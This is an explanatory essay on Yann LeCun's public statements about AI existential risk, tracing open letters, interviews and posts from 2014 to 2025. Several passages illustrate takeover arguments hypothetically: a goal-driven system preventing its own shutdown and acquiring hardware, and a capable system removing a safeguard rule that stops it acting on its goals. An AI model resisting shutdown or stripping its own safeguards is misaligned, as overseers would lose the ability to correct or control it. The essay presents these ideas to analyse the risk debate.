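# Yann LeCun's public stance on AI risk, 2014 to 2025

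## Who LeCun is and how his statements can be compared

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data and underlies most current AI systems. He worked for Facebook, which became Meta in 2021, from December 2013 until late 2025, and in that time became the best-known expert critic of the idea that AI could destroy humanity. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom later came to treat that danger as real. The three had worked together and knew the same technology, so expertise alone does not settle who is right.

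LeCun was already mocking fears about AI in 2016, and in September 2023, when public alarm was high, he gave a United States Senate committee a measured written statement. These dates don't fit well with the usual account of his views, which is that he found the fears reasonable but premature until the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and made large language models (systems that learn to predict text) famous, and that he ridiculed the fears afterwards. To find out what did change, one has to know whom he was speaking for, which fear he was answering, and which part of it he disputed.

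### From Bell Labs to Facebook

LeCun took his doctorate in Paris in 1987, spent a year in Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto, and joined AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey in 1988. Neural networks were then out of favour. In *Neural Net Worth*, a Communications of the ACM article on the Turing Award, he recalls reading a paper that used coded language to get round the field's taboo on the subject, and realising that Hinton was the man he needed to meet.

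At Bell Labs he developed the convolutional neural network, which applies one small detector across the whole image and so can pick out a pattern wherever it appears. It has far fewer numbers to learn than a network that connects every unit to every pixel, which has to learn what an edge looks like separately for each place in the image. Cash machines soon used the design to read the figures on cheques, and in early 2018 it was still the standard method for recognising images and video, according to Quartz's *Yann LeCun is stepping down as Facebook's head of AI research*.

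Most of the field accepted neural networks only after 2012, when Hinton and two students won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, by a wide margin. LeCun told Communications of the ACM that experimental results, not theorems, had convinced people. Having seen theoretical objections to his own work fail this way, he might well be impatient with theoretical arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe.

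He became a professor at New York University (NYU) in 2003 and directed its new Center for Data Science from 2012. On 9 December 2013 he announced on his Facebook page that he would lead a research laboratory for the company while staying at NYU part-time. *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013) reprinted the post. The laboratory's stated long-term goal was "major advances in Artificial Intelligence". In the nearer term, LeCun told the news agency AFP in *Facebook seeks to get smarter with big data*, intelligent systems could rank the items in users' news feeds and choose the advertisements they saw. The laboratory took the name Facebook AI Research (FAIR), and the acronym now stands for Fundamental AI Research.

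LeCun directed FAIR until January 2018, when Facebook brought in Jérôme Pesenti, a former IBM executive, to oversee research and applied AI together. LeCun became chief AI scientist and kept control of the laboratory's research direction, but gave up managing more than a hundred researchers and serving as the company's AI evangelist. He told Quartz that he was "quite happy to hand that over". He continued to evangelize, though, and in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), his statement to the Senate, he described his job as including advising the company on AI strategy and providing "thought leadership" to researchers and engineers at large. From 2018, he held a senior title and spoke publicly but ran no product, and it is often hard to tell his views from his employer's.

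LeCun was named one of three Turing Award winners in March 2019. The citation, reprinted in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), credits them with making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing".

### What people feared in 2014

An existential risk is one that could kill all humans or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The claim that AI poses such a risk is older than LeCun's career, but it reached a wide public within a year of his move to Facebook. It concerns machines that do not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match humans across most mental tasks, and a superintelligence would far surpass any human at nearly all of them. LeCun often rejects the term "AGI" and speaks of "human-level AI" instead.

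In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a joint opinion piece, *Stephen Hawking*, in The Independent. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Drawing on the mathematician Irving Good, they said a machine of superhuman intelligence could keep improving its own design. They asked whether humanity would simply promise to leave the lights on if a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem, but they did not ask for a ban.

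That summer Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about this worry. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it in August, as City A.M.'s *Elon Musk* noted, and tweeted that month that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest existential threat to humanity and that its developers were "summoning the demon". *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the remarks at greater length, including a less famous passage in which Musk leaned towards some national or international regulation. In November the online magazine Edge opened a debate around *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, with Bostrom's questions in the introduction.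 Bill Gates also expressed concern in a question-and-answer session on Reddit in January 2015.

Musk's demon is a hostile being, and much of the press understood the fear of AI that way. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) reported finding no "monstrous sentience" in the software of the time. Russell's argument does not depend on sentience, because in his reply to the Edge debate he said the danger lies in the ability to make high-quality decisions in pursuit of a badly specified goal.

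When a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the best-scoring plan will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective limits them. Suppose a city's traffic light controller has the single objective of minimising car journey times. The shortest journeys come from lights that never let pedestrians cross. This happens because the designers left pedestrians out of the objective, not because the controller is hostile to them. An engineer would notice and fix this fault the same morning, so the argument also depends on the premise that a very capable system might do irreversible damage before anyone could correct it.

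Instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to stay switched on and gain resources, suggests why correction might be difficult. Suppose a system's only goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. The goal includes nothing about survival or power, but the system can't compute digits while it is off, and it can compute more of them with more computers. The best plans for reaching the goal therefore include preventing a shutdown and acquiring hardware. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the general point some years earlier in a paper called *Basic AI Drives*. Much of AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control, starts from this problem.

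The distinction matters for judging LeCun. A convincing case that machines will not come to hate people, or want to rule them, does not address the risk of a badly specified goal, as in the traffic lights example. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar complaint in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published on Slate Star Codex in May 2015, about an expert who dismissed the danger on the ground that smart computers will not create their own goals. Alexander replied that, for anyone who had read Bostrom, this was exactly the problem. Each of LeCun's arguments therefore needs to be checked for whether it addresses badly specified goals or only hostile machines.

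### Five questions

"Sceptic" is too coarse a word for comparing statements made over eleven years. Five questions do better:

1. How far off is human-level AI or superintelligence?
2. How likely is it that such a system would cause a catastrophe?
3. Could people prevent the catastrophe, and by what means?
4. What should anyone do about it now?
5. How does LeCun describe the people who disagree with him?

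The answers can vary independently of one another. Slate Star Codex cites a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which AI researchers on average gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. People who already took the idea seriously may have been more likely to respond, as Alexander concedes. Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, then the outgoing director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit devoted to the risk, were among the most worried people in the debate, yet both were on record as expecting human-level AI considerably later than the survey average. Alexander concluded that the two camps differed over when to start preparing and hardly at all over when human-level AI would arrive. That was probably too simple, since the camps also differed over how likely a catastrophe was, but it does show that people can expect human-level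 AI to be far off and still worry about it.

When LeCun calls an AI catastrophe very unlikely, he may mean that it would not happen even if nobody took precautions, or that engineers will take the precautions needed to prevent it. The second claim is like calling a cholera outbreak in London very unlikely because the city has sewers. The two claims have quite different implications for what people should do now.

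LeCun's tone can change while his estimates stay the same. Alexander, who thought LeCun probably the most vocal sceptic of AI risk, compared two of his early statements. In one, LeCun says of questions about the singularity (the point at which machines surpass human intelligence) that it is "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". In the other, he explains Musk's worry without contempt and grants that an AI uprising is very unlikely and very distant, but adds that "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines", as bioethics panels did before genetic engineering was widely used. The longer statement touches on all five questions, though on prevention only by implication, while the short one jokes about distance and covers nothing else. Read alone, the short statement would make him seem dismissive and the longer one moderate, but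 nothing suggests that he changed his mind between them.

LeCun's estimate can also change while his wording stays the same. In 2023 he told the Senate committee that the most powerful AI systems were "quite far from approximating human intelligence". He attached no number to "far" there, or to "far out" in the earlier remark. If he meant half a century in 2014 and ten or fifteen years in 2023, his estimate changed a great deal even though he still said "far". Only dated estimates, where he gives them, can show whether this happened.

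### What each kind of record is worth

LeCun's signature on an open letter ties him to a particular text on a particular date. But someone else wrote the text, and people sign letters they broadly agree with even when they dislike much of the wording. A missing signature is weaker evidence still, unless he said why he didn't sign, because he may never have received the letter.

Interviews are useful because LeCun answers questions he did not choose, but journalists select and frame his answers. The Popular Science reporter said he was running researchers' replies in full, with little or no editing, which is about as good a record as an interview can provide. Even so, the headline contrasted Gates's fear with researchers who "know better", although LeCun had partly defended Musk, calling his comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". Alexander complained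 that articles on the subject kept returning to the same few sceptics, including LeCun, and left out researchers who were worried.

LeCun's social media posts are dated, in his own words with no editor, and often written within hours of whatever provoked him. He writes them for an audience, usually in reply to somebody, and sharp statements spread more widely than qualified ones. The posts are the best evidence of his tone but rather poor evidence of his considered estimates. Essays and formal debates are weaker evidence of his tone but better evidence of his considered views, because he gives his reasons at length. In a debate, though, the opponent's choice of claims determines which reasons come up.

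Testimony is the most carefully worded record and the least personal. LeCun's 2023 statement uses both "I" and "we", and the sentence that introduces its main recommendation, the open release of AI technology, begins "At Meta, we believe". He also told the senators that his work at the company did not involve developing products or policies, so he was presenting policies he had no part in making, though he may have agreed with all of them. The statement can therefore establish only what he was willing to say on the company's behalf. If it is milder than his posts from the same months, the setting is a likelier explanation than a change of mind.

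### The missing baseline

None of these records can be used to measure how working at Facebook affected LeCun's statements on AI risk. He joined the company in December 2013, and the public argument about AI and extinction took off the following spring. Nearly everything he has said on the subject therefore dates from after he took the job, which leaves no earlier set of statements for comparison. The company also had its own view. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, wrote in 2016 that "we should not be afraid of AI" and should hope for the good it would do.

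The closest thing to an earlier statement is a Google+ post from 2013, the year of his appointment. He wrote that hype had killed AI four times in five decades and that somebody had to stop it, referring to the field's history of extravagant promises and the funding cuts that followed when researchers failed to keep them. Anyone who holds that view has a reason, unrelated to Facebook's interests, to dislike talk of imminent superintelligence, whether hopeful or fearful. The post is therefore some evidence that his scepticism about timing was his own. It is not evidence of what he thought, before 2014, about the danger of a machine that did reach human level.

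Facebook is very unlikely to have hired LeCun for his views on AI risk, which few people were discussing at the time. But working there may have gradually influenced those views, through his colleagues and the criticisms he got used to rebutting, and the record after 2013 is not enough to distinguish that influence from conviction. His statements after leaving Meta in late 2025 partly make up for the lack of a baseline from before he joined, since he could then speak independently of the company. By then, though, he had his own AI company to promote.

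## Letters and principles he signed, and those he refused

The record of LeCun's signatures starts in January 2015, thirteen months after he joined Facebook. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark and others had started in 2014 to steer new technology away from large-scale risks, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, and an open letter came out of it. The text, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), lists LeCun as head of Facebook's AI laboratory, directly above Hinton and Bengio. (The institute's website gives 28 October as the publication date, months after the letter first circulated.)

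The signatories recommended "expanded research" to make sure that increasingly capable AI systems do what people want, and called such research "both important and timely". They did not ask anyone to stop any work. The words extinction, superintelligence and existential risk do not occur in the letter, and the research it covers ranges from economics and law to computer security. Bostrom, Musk and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, all signed it, but someone who worried only about software bugs and lost jobs could have signed it too.

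The letter's word "timely", which LeCun endorsed by signing, seems at odds with his April 2023 remark that it was "premature" to discuss how to make human-level systems safe. The two are consistent if the letter is about AI systems in general, including those already in use, and the remark is only about machines that nobody yet knows how to build. On that reading, his signature committed him to very little about existential risk.

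### A ban he supported

Six months later, LeCun signed an open letter calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Russell and the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh announced it on 28 July 2015 at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories defined autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans choose the targets. They expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years and to spread from armies to terrorists and dictators, since the weapons need no rare materials.

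LeCun's name appears, with his NYU and Facebook titles, in the copy of the 2015 open letter on AI weapons in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories on the day the letter was announced. The list attached to the letter by Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign to ban such weapons, gives only fourteen of more than 20,000 names, and LeCun's is not one of the fourteen.

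By signing, LeCun asked governments to prohibit a use of AI before anyone had mass-produced the weapons, so he does not oppose all regulation of AI or refuse to act before a harm happens. The danger in this case was people using machines to kill other people, not machines escaping control. The signatories also gave a reason likely to appeal to AI researchers, which was that the weapons could set off a "major public backlash against AI" and curtail the field's future benefits.

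### The Asilomar Principles

Of the texts LeCun appears to have signed, the Asilomar AI Principles come closest to addressing existential risk. The 23 principles came out of a second Future of Life Institute conference, held in California in January 2017. According to the programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), he gave a talk on 7 January in a session on whether and how human-level AI would arrive, then joined a panel on the subject with Bengio and others. He did not sit on either of the two superintelligence panels that afternoon.

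Participants had more influence over the Asilomar principles than signatories usually have over an open letter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers surveyed attendees beforehand, revised the list, had small groups rework it at the conference and then polled everyone on each version of each principle. They kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported.

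Most of the principles deal with matters such as privacy, transparency and shared prosperity. The last five, under the heading of longer-term issues in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), are about much more powerful systems:

- Principle 19: since there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".
- Principle 20: advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and deserves care and resources to match.
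- Principle 21: the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", call for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact".
- Principle 22: systems that improve or copy themselves in ways that could lead to rapid growth need "strict safety and control measures".
- Principle 23: people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ideals and for all humanity.

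LeCun very likely signed the Asilomar AI Principles, though the evidence is indirect. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an online explainer, names him among the sceptics of existential risk who agreed to the principles. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) claims the endorsement of AI research leaders at Facebook without naming them, and LeCun was the director of Facebook's AI research in January 2017. Neither of the institute's announcements confirms his signature by name.

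Principle 21 looks like a large concession from LeCun, who was already mocking fears of AI in 2016, but how much he conceded depends on what "expected impact" means. If it means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, as it usually does in the study of risk, a signatory who thinks the probability is tiny has promised only a small effort. The promise still matters, because a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, and governments spend a good deal of money to prevent accidents of that size.

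At least one signatory had misgivings that LeCun might have shared. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the institute that as a scientist he of course agreed with principle 19, but that it bothered him. He took it to imply that superhuman AI might come very soon, which he thought a distraction from job losses and from terrorists using AI. Tegmark was more positive. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018), he described the 2015 letter as written "in vague terms", whereas the 2017 principles "had real teeth" because they explicitly mentioned superintelligence and existential risk. The principles were stronger only in their wording, since they didn't require signatories to do anything by any date and no authority could enforce them.

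### The six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, less than four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories, who included Musk, Bengio and Russell, warned of "potentially catastrophic effects on society" (quoted in Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

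LeCun refused to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause on AI, and gave his reasons on 7 April in an online conversation with Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. They called the event *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea*, and VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call* reported an audience of thousands. The fullest record is *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, a machine transcript that a user of the online forum LessWrong edited heavily, so it is more reliable for the speakers' reasoning than for their exact words.

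He first called a delay in research "a new wave of obscurantism". He did not object to regulating products that reach the public, as governments do with drugs, cars and aircraft, but he saw no point in regulating research and development, which produces the knowledge that makes technology safer. He compared a pause to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press, which he said left that part of the world an intellectual backwater.

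The distinction between research and products fits his 2015 signatures well, since a weapon is a product, but it supports his opposition to the pause less well than he suggested. Later in the conversation he complained that OpenAI had turned from a research laboratory into a contract developer for Microsoft, and said of GPT-4 that "this is product development. It's not AI R&D." But the pause letter was aimed at GPT-4's successors. If those were products too, his objection to regulating research did not cover them, and he needed a different argument. He could reply that governments regulate a product when it reaches the public, and that training a model comes earlier. That is a fair answer for cars, but a weaker one for anyone who thinks a sufficiently capable model could do harm inside the company that trained it.

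LeCun also argued that future systems would be built differently from current language models and would be much more controllable, because engineers would give them objectives in line with human values. He said it was very unlikely that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would not be clever enough to design good objectives for it. Unlike the jokes about killer robots, this argument does address badly specified goals. But building a capable system and choosing good objectives for it are different skills. Competent engineers can design a traffic system and still fail to consider pedestrians.

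LeCun also argued from timing. He had no doubt that machines would equal or surpass humans in every domain "in the next few decades", but nobody had a blueprint for one, and he asked how anyone could design seatbelts for a car that does not exist. Ng argued that on a fifty-year journey to AGI, a six-month pause would make no useful difference. His argument works only if the journey is that long, and LeCun's "few decades" was already shorter than Ng's fifty years. In his newsletter, *AI startups face compute shortage (2023)*, Ng added that laboratories would not stop unless governments forced them to, and he thought such compulsion would be worse for innovation than the pause itself.

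An audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea. LeCun answered that if a small trial of a product revealed real harm, its makers should stop deploying it, and that cars and aircraft had become safe through repeated corrections. He conceded that harm is very difficult to identify before it occurs. Correction after the fact suits car brakes because a brake failure kills a few people and the survivors can improve the design, but people who fear extinction are worried about a failure that would allow no second attempt. LeCun's reply, that there is "no intrinsic qualitative difference" between AI and earlier technologies, denies that such a case exists. He supported this with the history of cars and aviation, which does not show that AI is similar.

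When asked why Bengio had signed the pause letter and he had not, LeCun said the difference was political. He described Bengio as an old and very good friend who saw company control of the technology for profit as intrinsically bad, a view LeCun did not share. That may explain part of Bengio's support for the pause, but it can't explain what Bengio signed next.

### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories and that LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, was not on it. The heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all signed. The Decoder's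 *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks* noted that Meta was also missing.

LeCun's absence from the signatories of the 2023 statement matters more than his refusal to sign the pause letter. The statement calls for no moratorium or other restriction, so none of his objections about obscurantism or printing presses applies to it. It ranks extinction by AI beside nuclear war, which implies that the probability is high enough to matter now. Asilomar principle 21 gave no such ranking, so each signatory could act on a private estimate of the probability. Seven weeks before the statement, LeCun had told Ng that a machine takeover was "completely implausible". Someone who believes that can consistently accept principle 21 and reject the statement.

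### The letters for openness

In the autumn LeCun signed the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which the software foundation Mozilla coordinated around the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 1,800 people eventually signed it, including Ng; France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot; and several prominent critics of large technology companies, such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League.

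The signatories acknowledged that malicious people can abuse openly available models, but argued that the same is true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control is the only protection against society-scale harm. They also warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power. They did not deny that AI might be catastrophic, and they said they disagreed among themselves about how developers should release open models.

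The text fit both LeCun's beliefs and his employer's interests. He had long argued for open research, and Meta was by then releasing its Llama models with open weights, so others could download the trained parameters and run or modify the models themselves. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported that in the same days he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to keep competitors out.

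The openness statement also undercuts Ng's reassurance in the April conversation that, although a government cannot recall an escaped virus, it can make a company shut down its servers. That is true of a model that runs only on its owner's machines. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, there may be thousands of copies, and no single company can switch them off. LeCun's own remedy, to stop deploying a product when it proves harmful, has the same weakness. Openness may still be safer overall, because many more people can find and repair faults, but its defenders cannot argue that a company could shut down a harmful open model.

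At the start of November, a group of researchers and investors also wrote to President Biden to object to possible restrictions on open-source AI. McNamara (2023), in *Open Source AI*, names the venture capitalist Martin Casado among them and does not mention LeCun. The letter's position matches LeCun's, but it is unconfirmed whether he signed it.

### A prohibition on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its most far-reaching request, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Its most prominent signatories were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (SiliconANGLE, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development*, 2025). LeCun seems not to have signed the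 statement or responded to it directly. As an example of the opposing camp, The Decoder cited his earlier criticism of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, for warning about AGI while building it.

It is fairly clear why LeCun would not sign. The statement would forbid development, and he had told Ng that governments should leave development alone. He also did not think the industry was close to superintelligence. Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) reports that he had argued since the beginning of the ChatGPT era that scaling up language models would not produce it. But the distance of superintelligence is a weak reason to refuse on its own, since a ban on something nobody can build yet restricts very little today. The ban would burden those who, like LeCun, expect to build it by another route.

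### Whether he moved or the requests did

| Document | Date | Request | LeCun's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities letter | January 2015 | More research on robust and beneficial AI | Signed |
| Autonomous weapons letter | July 2015 | Ban on weapons beyond human control | Signed |
| Asilomar Principles | January 2017 | Planning in proportion to risk, including existential risk | Very probably signed |
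| Pause letter | March 2023 | Halt of at least six months in training the largest models | Refused |
| Statement on extinction | May 2023 | Priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war | Did not sign |
| Joint statement on openness | October 2023 | Open models and public scrutiny | Signed |
| Letter to President Biden | November 2023 | No restrictions on open-source AI | Unconfirmed |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | Prohibition until there is consensus and public support | No record of signing |

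The Future of Life Institute asked for research in 2015, planning in 2017 and a ban by 2025. Principle 23 and the 2025 statement both set conditions for superintelligence, but only the 2025 statement would have barred anyone who did not meet them from building it. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2015 research letter with LeCun and, unlike him, also signed the 2025 statement, so judged by signatures alone, their positions changed much more than his.

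In 2023, LeCun stated a rule that explains most of the choices in the table: regulate uses and leave research free. It is consistent with his support for the weapons ban and his refusal to support the two halts. He signed the weapons letter eight years before he explained the rule to Ng, so he can't have invented it just to justify opposing the pause. The rule fits principle 22 less well, since that principle would let developers build self-improving systems only under strict controls. It also doesn't explain his position on the extinction sentence, where he and his former collaborators disagreed about the probability of extinction.

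Facebook's interests explain the table about equally well. The company had no weapons business to lose in 2015, the research letter and the principles did it no harm, a pause would have delayed its models, and openness was its strategy. The signatures don't show which explanation is right, because LeCun never signed anything in these years that would have hurt his employer much.

LeCun appears to have changed his position on what to do now. By May 2015 he was on record as wanting precautions like those that bioethics panels drew up for genetic engineering. In 2023 some defenders of the pause made nearly the same comparison, citing the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on containment rules for DNA experiments. Ng told LeCun that the analogy was poor, because viruses can escape from a laboratory and he saw no realistic risk that AI could. LeCun did not defend the comparison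 and went on to argue that machines would not want to dominate anyone.

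## Interviews and posts from 2014 to 2021

LeCun's earliest known complaint about how people talk about AI concerned hype, not extinction. He made it in a Google+ post in 2013, a few months before he joined Facebook. The post circulates in two wordings. The shorter one, that hype had killed AI four times in five decades, reached Slate Star Codex through an article in Slate. In the longer one, AI had "died" about four times because people made wild claims, often to impress potential investors. This version comes from *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (2014), the Integral Options blog's copy of an article by the psychologist Gary Marcus. Marcus called the post a kind of open letter to the media and used it to criticize a New York Times story in which he found nothing new except an unproven computer chip.

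The post helps explain why talk of killer robots irritated him. Newspaper readers can take wild fears about AI, like wild promises, to mean that human-level AI is nearly here. On Reddit the following spring, he had to answer the separate question of whether such a machine would be dangerous.

### Three sentences on Reddit

On 15 May 2014, five months after he started at Facebook, LeCun answered questions from the public on Reddit's machine learning forum. FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* collects many of his replies. Most of the questions were technical, but two were about the dangers of AI. One user asked for his biggest hopes and fears. Another asked whether the "Friendly AI" effort led by Yudkowsky was premature or fully worth the time. That effort was trying to work out how to build a superintelligence that would reliably act in humanity's interest.

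LeCun told the second user that machines "intelligent enough to present an existential risk" were still "very, very far" off, so people had time to think about how to deal with them. But he said the risk was "a problem we have to take very seriously", as earlier generations had done with biotechnology and nuclear technology.

LeCun did not say how many years he meant by "very, very far". When another user asked what the field had to solve in the next five to ten years, he listed learning from language, video and speech, and combining deep learning with reasoning. If that work took the whole decade, human-level AI was very unlikely to arrive before the mid-2020s, but he could have meant twenty years or two hundred.

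LeCun gave no probability of catastrophe either. His reference to machines becoming intelligent enough to present an existential risk implies that intelligence itself becomes dangerous past some level. He did not add his later argument that such a machine would be harmless unless somebody built it to be hostile. The phrase is limited evidence of his views, however, because he typed it in a live session and may have picked up the questioner's term.

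LeCun discussed prevention in his answer to the other user. He wrote that AI "will not happen one day out of the blue", and that its gradual arrival would leave time to find the right way of dealing with it. He said societies would need guidelines and safety measures to prevent misuse, and he expected AI to be about as disruptive as indoor plumbing, vaccines or the car. His answer did not address the problem Yudkowsky was working on, which is a machine that pursues the wrong goal without anyone misusing it. The safety measures he described concerned what people do with machines, and he compared AI to technologies that have no goals of their own.

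LeCun's whole answer on Reddit depends on AI arriving gradually, and he gave no reason there for expecting that. Alexander argued on Slate Star Codex a year later that the serious disagreement was about this point. If AI improves slowly, people can deal with the dangers as they meet them. In a "hard takeoff", where capabilities jump so fast that events run out of control, only work done beforehand helps. Russell drew a different lesson from the nuclear history that LeCun had invoked. He pointed out that Leo Szilárd invented the neutron chain reaction less than twenty-four hours after Ernest Rutherford confidently asserted that nobody would ever feasibly extract atomic energy. This is a good example against people who say "never", but it is weaker against LeCun, who did not say that. Szilárd's idea also took nine years to become a working reactor.

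LeCun did not clearly say whether he thought work on Friendly AI was premature. "Time to think" may mean that people should start thinking or that they can safely put it off. His comparisons with DNA experiments and nuclear power favour waiting, since biologists agreed on containment rules a few years after the first such experiments, and governments wrote most of the rules for nuclear power once reactors were running.

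He was courteous to people who disagreed with him, and that day he was scornful only of those with something to sell. He dismissed the start-up Vicarious, in which Musk had invested, as "mostly hype". He told readers not to be fooled by anyone who claimed to have solved artificial general intelligence, and to ask such people for their error rates on standard image-recognition tests.

### Ethics panels for a distant danger

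Later in 2014, Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and Musk made his remark about summoning the demon. Early in 2015, LeCun made his fullest call for precautions, a statement proposing AI ethics panels modeled on the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s. In it he said that Musk was very worried about threats to humanity's existence, and that this was also why Musk was building rockets to take people to other planets. He added, citing Bengio, that "we have quite a bit of time".

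Slate Star Codex quotes this statement without naming its source, which is very probably the Popular Science interview that appeared within days of Gates's Reddit session that January. The statement ends with a reference to "Yoshua", and in the interview the reporter goes straight from LeCun's partial defence of Musk to Yoshua Bengio, introducing him as the researcher LeCun has just mentioned.

The ethics panel was the furthest LeCun ever went on what to do now. On Reddit he had only asked people to take the problem seriously, but here he named an institution and wanted it in place early. It is less clear what the panel would have done, since bioethics panels could examine particular experiments and an AI panel in 2015 would have had no dangerous machine to examine. Russell and the people around him wanted technical research into how to specify goals, and an ethics panel is a poor substitute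 for that.

Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes a cooler passage from the same interview. Some people had asked what would stop a benevolent superintelligence from reprogramming itself to remove its safeguards against getting rid of humans. LeCun said that most of them were not AI researchers, or even computer scientists. He may well have been right about the numbers, although Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, was among the worried.

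It also did not answer the question. A fairly good answer is that a system that judges every change by its present goals would reject a change that made it stop caring about people. But this protects only safeguards that are part of its goals. If engineers add a separate rule that stops the system from acting on its goals, the system has a reason to remove the rule. The question therefore raises a real design problem, regardless of who asks it.

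In February LeCun was blunter in an interview with the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The interview covered, among other things, what he disliked about the singularity movement, according to Slashdot's *Facebook AI Director Discusses Deep Learning, Hype, and the Singularity*. He said that Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who did most to popularise the singularity, had sold a lot of books but contributed nothing to the science of AI. He also argued that the first part of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential one, so progress that seems to be exploding will probably reach some physical, economic or social limit and level off. This is a sound warning against extending curves forever, but it doesn't show where progress will level off, which could be far above human ability.

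LeCun's remark about things "so far out that we can write science fiction about it" comes from this interview. Alexander presented it as LeCun's view of singularity questions in general, but LeCun was answering a narrower question, whether people would be downloading their consciousness into computers within thirty years. He said not any time soon, declined to say never, and then made the remark, which is more reasonable in that context than it looks on its own.

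The interviewer also told him that AI researchers were extremely dismissive of the singularity in private but much more temperate in public, and asked whether this was because so many powerful people in Silicon Valley believed in it. LeCun did not deny this. He replied that researchers have to be optimistic without overselling, and honest with themselves, their funders and their employers. He called people who create hype either dishonest or self-deluded. He said that executives such as Musk, Zuckerberg and the founders of Google had to think ten to thirty years ahead, and so inevitably came to such questions. Zuckerberg was his employer, so his mild tone towards these executives may owe something to tact.

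According to one listener's summary of a recorded talk from about this time, LeCun said people should be talking about the problem but not acting on it yet, because there was some risk but less than the public believed. That is a step back from designing precautionary measures, but the change may come from the listener's paraphrase.

### The joke of February 2016

A year later LeCun posted on Facebook about the "purported AI Apocalypse", enclosing the whole post in mock computer tags that read "not being really serious". Luke Muehlhauser, who had by then left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for the charity evaluator GiveWell, reproduced the post in full on his website.

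In the first, LeCun repeated that the apocalypse was extremely unlikely and that any risk of it was at least a few decades away. He said robots could take over the world only after "many stupid engineering mistakes and ridiculously bad design" and a complete disregard for safety. He compared this to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off.

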